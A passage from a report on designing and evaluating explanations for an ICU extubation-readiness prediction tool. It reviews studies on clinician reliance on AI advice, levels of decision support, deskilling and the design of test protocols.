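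There are reasonable arguments for each order. Showing the evidence first lets the consultant consider it before the system's recommendation can anchor them, but if the software selects the evidence, the selection may reveal the recommendation anyway. Showing reasons only after a disagreement saves time when the consultant and the system agree, but a consultant who agrees would then never discover that the system had recommended extubation because of the type of admission.

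### Fitting the tool into a day of ward rounds

Extubation is rarely too urgent for a consultant to take a few seconds to record a view. The consultant can also assess cough and secretions, which the York score leaves out, and anchoring on the score could lead them to neglect that information. So it seems sensible to ask for the consultant's view before showing the score, although the experiments do not show that this order produces better decisions.

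Under the sample requirement earlier in the report, the system showed everything when the consultant opened the record. In a better version, the system would first show only the measurements and their 48-hour trends, in the same order for every patient, because putting the most influential group first would hint at the score. The consultant would examine the patient and select "extubate", "wait" or "unsure". The system would then show the score and its reasons together and state any disagreement plainly, as in Everett and colleagues' comparison.

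Between rounds, the software should message the nurse only after the score has stayed at "ready" for an hour, which should prevent many false alerts caused by brief changes. The nurse may then call the consultant, and should describe the patient first and mention the score last so that the consultant can form a view before hearing the software's advice.

An interruption is justified only if the score falls to "not ready" after a consultant has ordered an extubation. The team may remove the tube within minutes, so a message held until the next round would be useless.

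The timing requirement for the tool could therefore read as follows. The times are illustrative.

| Moment | Who sees it | What appears | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning, midday and evening rounds | Whoever leads the round | Measurements and trends, then the score and reasons | Measurements on opening the record; score within 2 seconds of recording a view |
| Between rounds, 8am to 6pm | Bedside nurse | One silent message that the score has stayed at "ready" for an hour, with the main change and a reminder to check cough and secretions | Within 15 minutes of the end of that hour |
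| 6pm to 8am, outside rounds | Nobody | New "ready" scores wait for the next round | No messages |
| After an order to extubate, while the tube is still in | Bedside nurse | An alarm if the score falls to "not ready", with the measurement that changed most | Within 1 minute, at any hour |

The hospital can keep the test and pass marks from the earlier sample requirement, but should apply them to the consultants' displays as well as the nurses' messages. Delivery times alone are not enough, because a message can arrive on time when the nurse is busy with another patient.

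The hospital can also use the system's log to check whether consultants dismiss the advice. If they change their minds after disagreeing with it as rarely as the veterinary radiologists did, and many of the patients they chose to keep on the ventilator come off it easily the next day, asking for their view before showing the score may be preserving their caution. The hospital should then try showing the score as soon as the record opens and compare the results.

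## Choosing how much help to give

A system can show the right information at the right moment and still do too much or too little of the consultant's thinking. The table lists eight levels of support for an extubation decision, roughly in order of how much the system contributes.

| Level | What the consultant might see | Reasoning left to the consultant |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing, unless the system expects its advice to help | All of it |
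| Highlighted data | "Blood oxygen has fallen since this morning" | Working out what the change means and what to do |
| Evidence for and against the consultant's hypothesis | The consultant enters "ready" and sees findings on both sides | Forming the hypothesis, weighing the evidence, deciding |
| Options to consider | "Extubate now, or repeat the breathing trial at midday" | Choosing, and thinking of options the list leaves out |
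| Options to avoid | "Avoid extubating on the current oxygen setting" | Finding a good plan among the rest |
| Critique of the consultant's plan | "Of similar patients extubated at this stage, 30% needed the tube back" | Making the plan and judging the objection |
| One recommendation | "Extubate" | Checking the advice against the patient |
| Prepared order | A completed extubation order awaiting a signature | Noticing a reason not to sign |

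Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, draw a boundary just before the prepared order and call for explicit, informed approval for each patient before such an order takes effect. A signature shows that someone approved the order, not that they thought about it, so prepared orders suit routine tasks better than extubation.

Clinicians disagree about how much help they want. Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022), in *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 17 nurses, doctors and other prescribers who were using a live score for patient deterioration. Some wanted the score to come with a specific recommended action. Others preferred to use it as a reason to look at the patient again.

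A system can affect people's decisions even when it withholds advice. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022), 1,096 members of the public estimated the risk that defendants would break the conditions of their pretrial release. One group saw an algorithm's estimate only when software predicted that it would improve on their own, which happened in 37% of cases. Their average error was 38 percentage points, compared with 42 for people who always saw the estimate and 44 for people who never did. But this group missed more of the defendants who went on to break their conditions (51%, against 42% for people who always saw the estimate). A hospital that tried withholding advice selectively would have to check both average error and missed cases, and tell consultants that a lack of advice does not confirm their plan.

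### Small hints can change a plan

Levels of help that leave the decision to the physician can still influence it. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked 25 physicians to think aloud while planning treatment for four difficult patients with sepsis. The main choices were fluids, drugs to raise blood pressure, and diuretics, which remove excess fluid. For one patient, every version of the software mentioned diuretics in some way. Of the 19 physicians who used the software for that patient, 12 considered diuretics and nine prescribed them. Only one of the six physicians without the software considered them.

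Highlighted data had a less predictable effect. The software flagged one patient's history of heart valve disease, which is normally a reason for caution with fluids. Four of the five physicians who saw the flag looked for other signs of heart trouble and decided that the problem had resolved. They then felt able to give more fluid, whereas none of the six unaided physicians gave this patient more than a litre. The flag improved how they examined the evidence, but not necessarily what they decided. A list of the patient's typical features had no visible effect on anyone.

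Some physicians also dropped a plan after seeing that few colleagues had chosen it for similar patients. That could be a problem for extubation, because showing consultants what their colleagues did would reinforce any caution they share.

### A trial of three forms of advice

The best evidence on how much help to give comes from *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), a randomised experiment by some of the same researchers. It tested three levels of the scale with 228 critical care physicians in the United States.

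The model behind the advice finds the 100 past patients most similar to the current one, groups them by treatment, and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. The researchers first compared its recommendations with clinicians' decisions for 6,928 past patients. Overall, the recommendations were associated with better outcomes. That advantage disappeared in two groups of complex patients: those with abnormal results in many organ systems, and those for whom very different treatments all seemed possible.

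The experiment used six such complex cases. Each physician treated four to six of them and saw advice for all but one, chosen at random. Depending on the group, the advice was one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. A panel of five sepsis experts had rated the 14 to 16 possible treatments for each patient without seeing the advice. A decision counted as optimal if it had the panel's top rating for that patient.

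| Advice | Physicians' optimal decisions | Optimal decisions if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians did significantly better with one recommendation than with options to avoid. No form of advice differed significantly from no advice, although the single recommendation came close (p = 0.077). Surprisingly, physicians who received mostly poor recommendations did much better than the recommendations themselves, and at least as well as physicians who received none.

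The researchers had expected the less directive forms to protect physicians' judgement. To find out why these forms didn't, the researchers placed the treatments on a grid, with fluids along one side and blood pressure drugs along the other. Physicians who saw a recommendation chose exactly that treatment in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians. This increase was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor, which suggests some over-reliance. But many physicians who saw a poor recommendation chose a treatment one step away on the grid, for example by accepting the advice on fluids and changing the drugs. These neighbouring treatments were far more likely to be optimal than treatments further away.

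This is the "indirect influence" of the title, which the researchers also call advice adaptation. The recommendation seems to have prompted physicians to reconsider the patient. One wrote, "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision." Physicians who saw a list of options to consider often chose one even when the list was poor, and contradictory suggestions frustrated some of them. Options to avoid had little effect unless the advice was poor, in which case physicians avoided good treatments because the system had warned against them.

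The researchers added the analysis of adaptation after collecting the data, so it needs some caution. Adaptation also worked partly because the best treatment was often one step from the poor recommendation. If the system had been badly wrong, moving part of the way towards its advice would have made decisions worse. The study included only six cases, all complex, so the results may not apply to routine patients.

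In an earlier study, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) observed 24 intensive-care clinicians using an older sepsis model. Some always ignored its advice, some relied on it in every decision, and some accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole. A fourth group negotiated, following one part of a recommendation while changing or delaying another. Explanations made clinicians more confident in the system but did not seem to affect how often they agreed with it.

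Extubation allows less compromise, because a tube is either in or out. A screen that accepts only "extubate" or "wait" rules out any compromise. The hospital could also let consultants record a condition, such as "extubate if she passes another breathing trial at midday" or "extubate once a second nurse is free", so that those who half agree with the system can act on that.

### Evidence for the clinician's own hypothesis

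Tim Miller, whose review of research on explanation appears earlier, proposes a more radical change in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). He describes two imaginary friends. Bluster always says what you should do and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives you evidence for and against it. Miller argues that most explainable systems resemble Bluster and that systems like Prudence would serve experts better.

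Under this approach, which Miller calls evaluative AI, the system may rule out unlikely options but does not have to recommend one. The clinician chooses a hypothesis, sees the evidence for and against it, and can then examine another. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every possibility did little better. The best decisions came from trainees who quickly settled on an idea and then looked for evidence against it.

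Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a system using weights of evidence. A weight is usually the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the measure used earlier to show how much a weak cough should change a consultant's estimate. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the weights can be added up. The example below uses invented figures for the hypothesis that extubation will fail.

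| Finding | Likelihood ratio | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cough | 9 | +0.95 |
| Heavy secretions | 3 | +0.48 |
| Good oxygenation | 0.5 | −0.30 |
| Blood group | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 13.5 | +1.13 |

On a unit where 10% of extubations fail, this evidence would raise the patient's risk to 60%. An irrelevant finding gets a weight of zero, so a designer can leave it out. But adding the weights is correct only if the findings are independent among patients who fail and among those who succeed. Cough and secretions probably aren't, because a weak cough lets secretions build up, so adding their weights may count some evidence twice.

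Tests of the approach have had mixed results. In Le and colleagues' experiments, people made more accurate decisions with evidence than with recommendations and relied less on the system, though they rejected good advice slightly more often. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no improvement in decisions. People who received evidence took longer, and many engaged with it only superficially. Miller had anticipated that people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too.

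The closest thing to a test with clinicians is *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2025), an 18-month Norwegian case study of the development of software that predicts cerebral palsy from videos of infants. The developers first tried to explain the model's inner workings, which did not satisfy the clinicians. A simple graph of the prediction worked better, because clinicians could compare it with their own assessment. But only three clinicians and nine infants took part, and the clinicians saw each prediction after deciding on further treatment, so the study shows what made them willing to trust the software but not whether it improved their decisions.

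### Making people think first

A less drastic approach keeps the recommendation but makes people think before they accept it. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and a "diagnostic time-out" before a doctor settles on a diagnosis. Asking for a provisional decision before showing the advice, as discussed in the previous section, is also a form of cognitive forcing.

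Miller reports that three forcing designs slightly reduced over-reliance in experiments with the public but did not significantly improve performance, and that participants liked them least. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested three such designs on a task closer to medicine, in which 373 participants judged the risk that psychiatric patients would be violent. The designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who presumably need them most.

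*AI Watchdog* also cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, which suggest that explanations reduce over-reliance only if checking the advice takes less effort than doing the task unaided. "Her blood oxygen has fallen to 91%" meets this condition because a consultant can check it in seconds, but checking a chart of 25 contributions would take longer than examining the patient.

### Asking why and trying another plan

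Interactive explanations let clinicians choose how much help they get. They might ask why a score is low, request more detail, or change an input to see how the prediction changes. In one version of the software that Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues studied, physicians selected a treatment plan and saw the predicted risk for similar patients who had received it, and how often other clinicians had chosen it.

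Comparing the predicted risks of different treatments helped physicians choose between plans they already had in mind. When the risks were about the same, some physicians were reassured that several choices were reasonable. But the predictions can be misleading. For one patient, the software predicted the best outcome from stopping both fluids and blood pressure drugs. One likely reason is that clinicians stop these treatments when patients are already recovering, which makes stopping look beneficial. One physician was surprised by the prediction, then thought of a possible explanation involving a sedative and changed the plan accordingly.

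A consultant who asked an extubation system "what if we take the tube out now?" could get a similarly overoptimistic answer. The records contain extubation outcomes only for patients whose clinicians judged them ready after listening to their cough. The system should display this limitation next to the answer, or the developers should remove the option to ask the question.

Clinicians can also change the inputs without using an interactive screen. The deterioration score in Schwartz and colleagues' study drew on nursing notes and on how often nurses recorded vital signs. Some nurses said they had changed, or would change, how they documented care to make the score match their own concern. That may improve the score for one patient, but it also changes the data the model depends on.

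Physicians seem only modestly interested in interaction. In written comments after the 2026 sepsis trial, 23 physicians asked for a causal explanation of the advice, and only five wanted a more interactive system. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest showing the most direct information first and letting physicians explore further.

### Adjusting help to experience

Junior doctors have more to gain from a system. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists made their own diagnoses and then reviewed an AI's suggestions. They corrected 35% to 47% of their mistakes. They also abandoned some correct diagnoses, but all five did better overall.

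They also have more to lose when the system is wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were always right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
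|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of software that detects collapsed lungs, is also evidence against treating seniority as a safeguard. Emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases with the software's help, so they had been missing many of these cases without it.

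When juniors ask for more explanation, it is therefore risky to give them a longer argument for the recommendation, since they may be least able to find its flaws. They need reasons they can check at the bedside and someone to ask. For extubation, the system could show a junior doctor the same evidence it shows a consultant, add the normal ranges, and require a call to the consultant whenever the doctor wants to extubate against a "not ready" score or is unsure about a "ready" one.

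Job titles are also a crude measure of how much help someone needs. The clinicians interviewed by Schwartz and colleagues expected to rely more on a score at night, when they had more patients and knew them less well. A consultant covering an unfamiliar unit may need detail that the regular team can skip.

### How the system did with similar patients

Knowing how often the system had been right about similar patients could help a clinician judge its recommendation. In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) recommend that designers of clinical systems provide this information, based on their earlier study with 272 participants. According to the article's abstract, stating the system's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but information about similar cases did, and was "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident".

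The original study is weaker support than this suggests. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) recruited members of the public online and asked them to predict whether people earned more than $80,000 a year, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. The researchers trained a second model on the AI's past mistakes to sort the people whose incomes were being predicted into groups for which the AI was more or less reliable. In one condition, participants saw the AI's accuracy for the group that each person belonged to.

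| What participants saw | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without the AI, and people who saw ordinary confidence scores did at least as well as those who saw accuracy for similar people. When the AI was wrong, both groups followed it less than people who saw only its prediction if the extra information correctly signalled doubt, but more if it was falsely reassuring. In the falsely reassuring cases, seeing accuracy for similar people almost doubled the odds of following the bad advice. The group who saw it still did slightly better in these cases than the group who saw confidence scores, but chance could explain the difference.

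Participants also learned after every prediction whether they had been right, which consultants do not. The idea still seems worth testing for extubation because it requires no knowledge of how the model works. The screen might display, "Of 60 similar patients whom the system called ready and staff extubated, 41 did well." It should also show the uncertainty, since with 60 patients the true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 79%.

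### Loss of skill

If a system regularly does part of the reasoning, clinicians may become worse at that part. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software highlights possible growths on the video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without such software before and after four Polish centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these examinations before and 22.4% afterwards.

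A fall of six percentage points within months is worrying, but the study was observational, so it does not prove that the doctors lost skill. The patients examined without the software may have differed between the two periods, or the doctors may have been busier. The study also does not show whether the doctors would regain any skill they lost.

Clinicians may also stop questioning a system as they get used to it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who used software to detect blood clots in the lungs, across more than 100,000 scans. At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the software flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%. The rejection rate alone doesn't show whether they became less vigilant or learned that the software was usually right.

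Advice can also improve people's own judgment. In Noti and Chen's experiment, people gave their own estimate before any advice appeared. That first estimate was at least as accurate as the algorithm's 62% of the time among people who received selective advice, 58% among those who always received it and 52% among those who never did. Each person made only 50 predictions, so the result is weak evidence about years of use, but it suggests that people can learn from a combination of practice without advice and occasional correction.

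For extubation, the skills most at risk are probably those the system appears to make unnecessary, such as reading a trend in the measurements. A consultant who stops doing this would be less able to catch the system's errors and would struggle when the software was unavailable. Trainees might never learn it. The hospital could check for this loss of skill by having staff assess past patients without the system, once before introducing it and then every year, using different patients of similar difficulty each time.

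### When the system is better

All this assumes that clinicians' judgement is worth protecting. If a system is clearly more accurate than they are, leaving more of the decision to them reduces accuracy. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* presents the argument that physicians often dismiss correct suggestions in favour of their first impression, so a human check can add errors instead of removing them.

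*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) tested an AI that classified 80% of skin-cancer images correctly. Participants classified 53% correctly on their own and 67% with the AI's help, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People can rely too much on a model and still benefit greatly from it overall. In the citation experiment from the start of this report, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, a supporting citation cut the rate at which physicians resisted wrong advice from 92% to 35%, yet their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model's help.

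The sepsis trial suggests the opposite, because physicians did far better than the system's recommendations. The right level of support therefore depends on whether the physician or the system is more often right when they disagree, and this can differ between routine and complex patients even for the same model.

How much help to give also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose the system predicts that a patient is ready for extubation, the consultant wants to wait, and the system is right in seven of ten such disagreements. Over those ten, a design that encourages consultants to hold firm would cause seven unnecessary delays and prevent three failed extubations. Judged by accuracy alone, it is a bad design. But if each delay lasts one day, the design is worthwhile for anyone who considers a failed extubation worse than about two and a third extra days on the ventilator.

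The hospital cannot measure that seven in ten directly, because nobody knows what would have happened to the patients who waited. It can learn more from the opposite disagreement, by running the model on past records to find patients it scores "not ready" whom consultants extubated anyway, and counting how many did well. If most did well, a bare "not ready" recommendation would mainly add delay, and the consultant needs the evidence behind it. If most failed, the hospital has good reason to state the recommendation plainly and ask for a second opinion before anyone overrules it.

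## Testing the explanation with clinicians

A consultant may like an explanation, understand it and still make worse decisions with it. To test for this, a hospital has to show consultants past cases with known outcomes, including some the system gets wrong, and record what they decide. Jia and colleagues planned to judge the York explanations by task performance, which for extubation means the quality of the decisions, and by the clinician's mental model of how the system behaves and where it goes wrong. The evidence so far comes from clinical tasks other than extubation.

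### Setting up the test

The test needs to compare at least three conditions: clinicians working unaided, clinicians who see the system's output alone, and clinicians who see the output with its explanation. Without the second condition, the hospital cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the output.

A fourth arm could show a deliberately poor explanation, such as one generated for another patient. If consultants respond to it in the same way as to a good explanation, they are probably not using the content. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment outside medicine in which both good and poor explanations made people follow advice more.

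Clinicians differ a lot from one another, so it helps if each one works in every arm, but they must not remember the patients from one arm to the next. In *Radiomics-Based AI Model to Assist Clinicians in Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis*, doctors read brain scans with and without a model's help in two sessions four weeks apart, and each doctor saw the patients in a different order. A hospital that cannot wait four weeks can rotate the patients between arms, as in the dilution test proposed earlier.

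The participants should be the people who will use the system. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that in the skin-diagnosis research led by Orson Xu, described earlier, every type of explanation made non-experts more accurate, but clinicians did best when they saw the prediction alone. The two groups had different tasks, so expertise may not account for all of the difference. Still, a vendor that had tested only members of the public would have added an explanation, and the clinicians would have done better without it.

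Some of the system's advice has to be wrong, because otherwise a consultant who accepts everything gets a perfect score. The best source of wrong advice is past cases that the system got wrong. The explanations are then genuine, and may contain the clues to the error that an explanation is supposed to provide. Researchers should tell participants that the advice can be wrong, but not how often. They should also vary when the errors appear, because an early one could make consultants suspicious of all the advice that follows. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* cites evidence that trust drops quickly after an error and recovers slowly.

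Before seeing the advice, each consultant records a decision and an estimate of the chance that extubation will succeed. But trials that varied the order of decision and advice suggest that answering first may change how people use the advice. If the real screen will show the score immediately, the researchers should also show it immediately for some of the patients in the test.

### Measuring reliance

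For answers on a numerical scale, the usual measure is the weight of advice, which appeared earlier in the heart-attack experiment:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose a doctor first prescribes 100 ml of fluid an hour, the system advises 300, and the doctor settles on 150. The doctor has moved 50 ml of the 200 ml gap towards the advice, so the weight is 0.25. The weight is 0 if the doctor ignores the advice and 1 if the doctor adopts it. It is negative if the doctor moves away from the advice, and above 1 if the doctor goes past it.

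The measure becomes erratic when the first answer is already close to the advice. A doctor who changes an answer from 290 to 270 after advice of 300 scores −2, although the change is small. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, therefore leave out cases in which the clinician and the model roughly agreed from the start.

Weight of advice also does not distinguish good advice from bad, so Nicolson and colleagues add a second measure in their study of estimates of a fetus's age. They count a clinician as relying on the model if the clinician's final estimate is closer to the model's than the first one was. They classify this reliance as appropriate if the model's estimate was more accurate than the clinician's first estimate, and as over-reliance if it was less accurate.

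This definition can count an improved answer as over-reliance. Suppose a fetus is 30 weeks old, the clinician first estimates 29 weeks, the model estimates 33, and the clinician changes to 30. The final answer is exactly right but counts as over-reliance. The definition concerns whether moving towards the model was justified, so a tester also needs to measure whether answers improved.

For extubation, researchers can calculate the weight of advice from the consultant's estimate of success. They can score the decision itself, to extubate or wait, with the two proportions from the start of this report: how often consultants switch to the advice when it is right, and how often they keep their own decision when the advice is wrong.

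### When accuracy rises but consultants catch fewer errors

Overall accuracy can hide the failure the test is meant to find. Suppose a system gives 100 recommendations, each between two options, and 80 are right. Adding an explanation raises consultants' acceptance of right advice from 85% to 92%, and of wrong advice from 40% to 55%. A consultant who rejects wrong advice makes the right decision, so overall accuracy rises from 80% to 82.6% even though consultants accept more wrong advice.

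| Out of 100 recommendations | Output alone | Output with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 68 | 73.6 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 12 | 9 |
| **Correct decisions** | **80** | **82.6** |
| Right advice rejected | 12 | 6.4 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 8 | 11 |

With the explanation, correct decisions rise from 80 to 82.6, but consultants catch nine of the system's 20 errors instead of 12. They also become worse at telling good advice from bad, with the gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong advice shrinking from 45 percentage points to 37. The explanation has mainly made them more likely to accept the system's advice, which improves accuracy because the system is usually right.

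If all 100 recommendations were for extubation, the explanation would prevent 5.6 needless delays and cause 3 more failed extubations. The hospital should reject the explanation if it considers a failed extubation more than about 1.9 times as bad as a needless delay.

The effect on accuracy depends on how often the system is wrong. In the table below, the acceptance rates stay the same and only the share of correct advice changes.

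| Share of advice that is right | Correct decisions, output alone | Correct decisions, with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | 92% |
| 80% | 80% | 82.6% |
| 50% | 72.5% | 68.5% |

When the advice is right in less than about 68% of cases, the explanation lowers clinicians' accuracy. Two researchers could therefore test the same explanation on similar consultants and reach opposite conclusions because one included more wrong advice. Test reports should give separate results for right and wrong advice, so that a hospital can calculate the overall effect on accuracy at its own system's error rate.

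### How many clinicians to test

Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. By the standard formula, a study needs about 170 decisions about wrong advice in each arm to detect the rise in acceptance from 40% to 55%, and about 320 decisions about right advice in each arm to detect the rise from 85% to 92%.

If a fifth of the advice is wrong, as on the imagined ward, a test with 320 decisions about correct advice has only 80 about wrong advice. It would probably detect the benefit but would miss the harm about half the time. If it detected only the benefit, the vendor could truthfully report that the explanation significantly increased acceptance of correct advice and had no significant effect on acceptance of wrong advice.

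One solution is to include a higher proportion of wrong advice than clinicians would meet on the ward. In the sample requirement earlier in this report, half of the 40 "ready" scores were wrong, and to pass, the explanation had to increase the rejection of wrong advice by ten percentage points. If consultants reject 60% of wrong advice without the explanation, detecting a rise to 70% takes about 350 decisions about wrong advice in each arm. A consultant who sees each patient once, half of them with the explanation, contributes ten of these decisions to each arm. The test therefore needs about 35 consultants.

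The true number is probably higher, because some patients' cases mislead nearly everyone and some consultants respond to explanations more than others. Consultants who notice that half the advice is wrong may also become more suspicious of it than they would be at work.

### Testing the clinician's mental model

Task performance shows whether decisions improved for the patients in the test. A consultant's mental model of the system is a better guide to what will happen with other kinds of patients, because a consultant who knows what the system ignores can discount its advice when the missing information matters.

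*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of this kind, built around a system that recommends whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 based only on how severe the COVID-19 is. In two of the ten invented cases, the system would recommend sending home a patient who needed admission because of their cancer treatment, such as one who had kidney trouble three days after chemotherapy. A health professional who understood the system's limits would overrule it.

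The 23 participants judged five patient cases with the score alone and then five with the score and an explanation, which included a chart of each input's contribution. The explanation did not significantly improve their trust, their satisfaction or their reported understanding of how the system reached its recommendations. Wysocki and colleagues conclude that it did little to help people understand the model's limitations, but also report that it reduced automation bias. The second finding is hard to interpret because each half of the test contained only one misleading case and everyone saw the cases in the same order, so a difference between the halves could come from the cases or from practice.

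Asking people whether they understand a system is also a weak test of whether they do. For extubation, the researchers could show consultants two patients who differ only in how strong their cough is, then ask which will get the better score from the York model. The right answer is that both will get the same score. The researchers could also ask consultants to predict a new patient's score, or to pick out the patients the system is most likely to be wrong about.

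### Drug doses in intensive care

In one of the larger experiments with specialists, Nagendran and colleagues (2023) gave 86 intensive-care doctors 16 written cases of sepsis each and asked what doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure they would give. Depending on the case, the doctor saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI system's suggested doses, or the AI's suggestion with a simple explanation of which inputs had mattered most.

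The AI's suggestions strongly influenced doctors' doses, but adding the explanation did not increase that influence. Compared with what unaided doctors prescribed for the same patients, the average fluid dose shifted by 90 ml an hour when doctors saw the suggestion alone and by 85 ml an hour when they also saw the explanation. The dose of the blood pressure drug shifted by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute in both cases. Doctors took about 80 seconds per case in every arm, so the explanation did not noticeably slow them down.

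The researchers offer several possible reasons. The suggestion alone may already have persuaded everyone open to persuasion, or the explanation may have been too basic. Some doctors said the inputs it listed made little physiological sense.

The study could measure only how much the suggestions influenced doctors, because nobody knows the correct doses for these patients. An explanation could have made doctors follow good suggestions more and bad ones less without changing the average shift. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that feature importance makes advice more persuasive, but it doesn't show whether feature importance helps doctors tell good advice from bad.

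Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested discernment more directly in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, using the simulation that also produced the eye-tracking results described earlier. Thirty-eight doctors took part, 19 of whom supplied the eye-tracking data. They prescribed doses for six patients before and after seeing the system's advice, which was dangerously wrong for two of the patients. They also said whether they would stop the system if it were about to give its recommended doses automatically.

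The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe recommendations, but that figure includes cases in which the doctor asked for a senior opinion. Junior doctors asked for one more often than senior doctors (70% against 28%). After one of the two unsafe recommendations, a researcher playing the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind, which succeeded only 5% of the time.

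The researchers deliberately chose extreme errors, so the results are reassuring about those but less informative about subtle ones. Festor and colleagues also acknowledge that their definition of "unsafe" could make doctors look more vigilant than they are. The study had no arm without explanations, so its results cannot be attributed to them.

The weight of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations, which seems to conflict with the doctors' readiness to stop the unsafe ones. But the same weight produces a much larger change in dose when the advice is extreme. With a weight of 0.2, a doctor who starts at 100 ml an hour ends at 110 after advice of 150, and at 200 after advice of 600. Testers should therefore also report the final doses and how many were dangerous.

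### An average that hides differences between clinicians

Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and a junior obstetric doctor to estimate the age of fetuses from ultrasound images of the head. In three rounds at least a day apart, the participants judged 65 images unaided, then with a model's estimate, and then with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation showed parts of past images that the model had identified as similar.

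| What the clinician saw | Average error |
|---|---|
| Image only | 23.5 days |
| Image and the model's estimate | 15.7 days |
| Image, estimate and explanation | 14.3 days |
| (The model on its own) | 9.4 days |

The estimate helped a great deal, but the further gain of 1.4 days from the explanation was not statistically significant. The increase in average weight of advice, from 0.65 to 0.71, was not significant either. Participants became slightly more confident, but their reported trust in the model did not rise.

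Individual results varied widely around the average. With the explanation, six participants improved, three of them cutting their error by about six or seven days, and four got worse, two of them by more than four days. One of those who got worse said that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Neither age, experience nor attitude to AI predicted who would benefit.

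The result was not significant, but with ten participants, the individual results are compatible with an average improvement of up to about 4.5 days or a worsening of up to about 1.7 days. Some of the variation may be ordinary inconsistency, since nobody repeated a stage to show how much a clinician's error changes without new help. The explanation always came last, so practice could account for some of the improvement. Sonographers routinely establish a fetus's age by measuring the head, not by judging its appearance, so they may have been readier to accept help with this task.

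### Explanations of biased models

Developers often argue that explanations will help doctors notice when a model has learned something it should not have. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in an influential early study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with sudden breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Some of the AI predictions came from models deliberately biased towards, for example, diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps, which for the biased models highlighted parts of the X-ray irrelevant to the diagnosis.

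| AI prediction | Change in accuracy without explanation | Change in accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| From a standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| From a biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Both changes are relative to the clinicians' unaided accuracy of 73%. The heat maps recovered about two of the 11 points lost to the biased advice, and that gain could be due to chance. So clinicians may miss a fault, or not act on it, even when an explanation shows it plainly. This experiment did not test written explanations, but a sentence such as "admission under surgery raised this score" may be easier to question than a coloured patch on an X-ray.

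### Studies in which explanations helped

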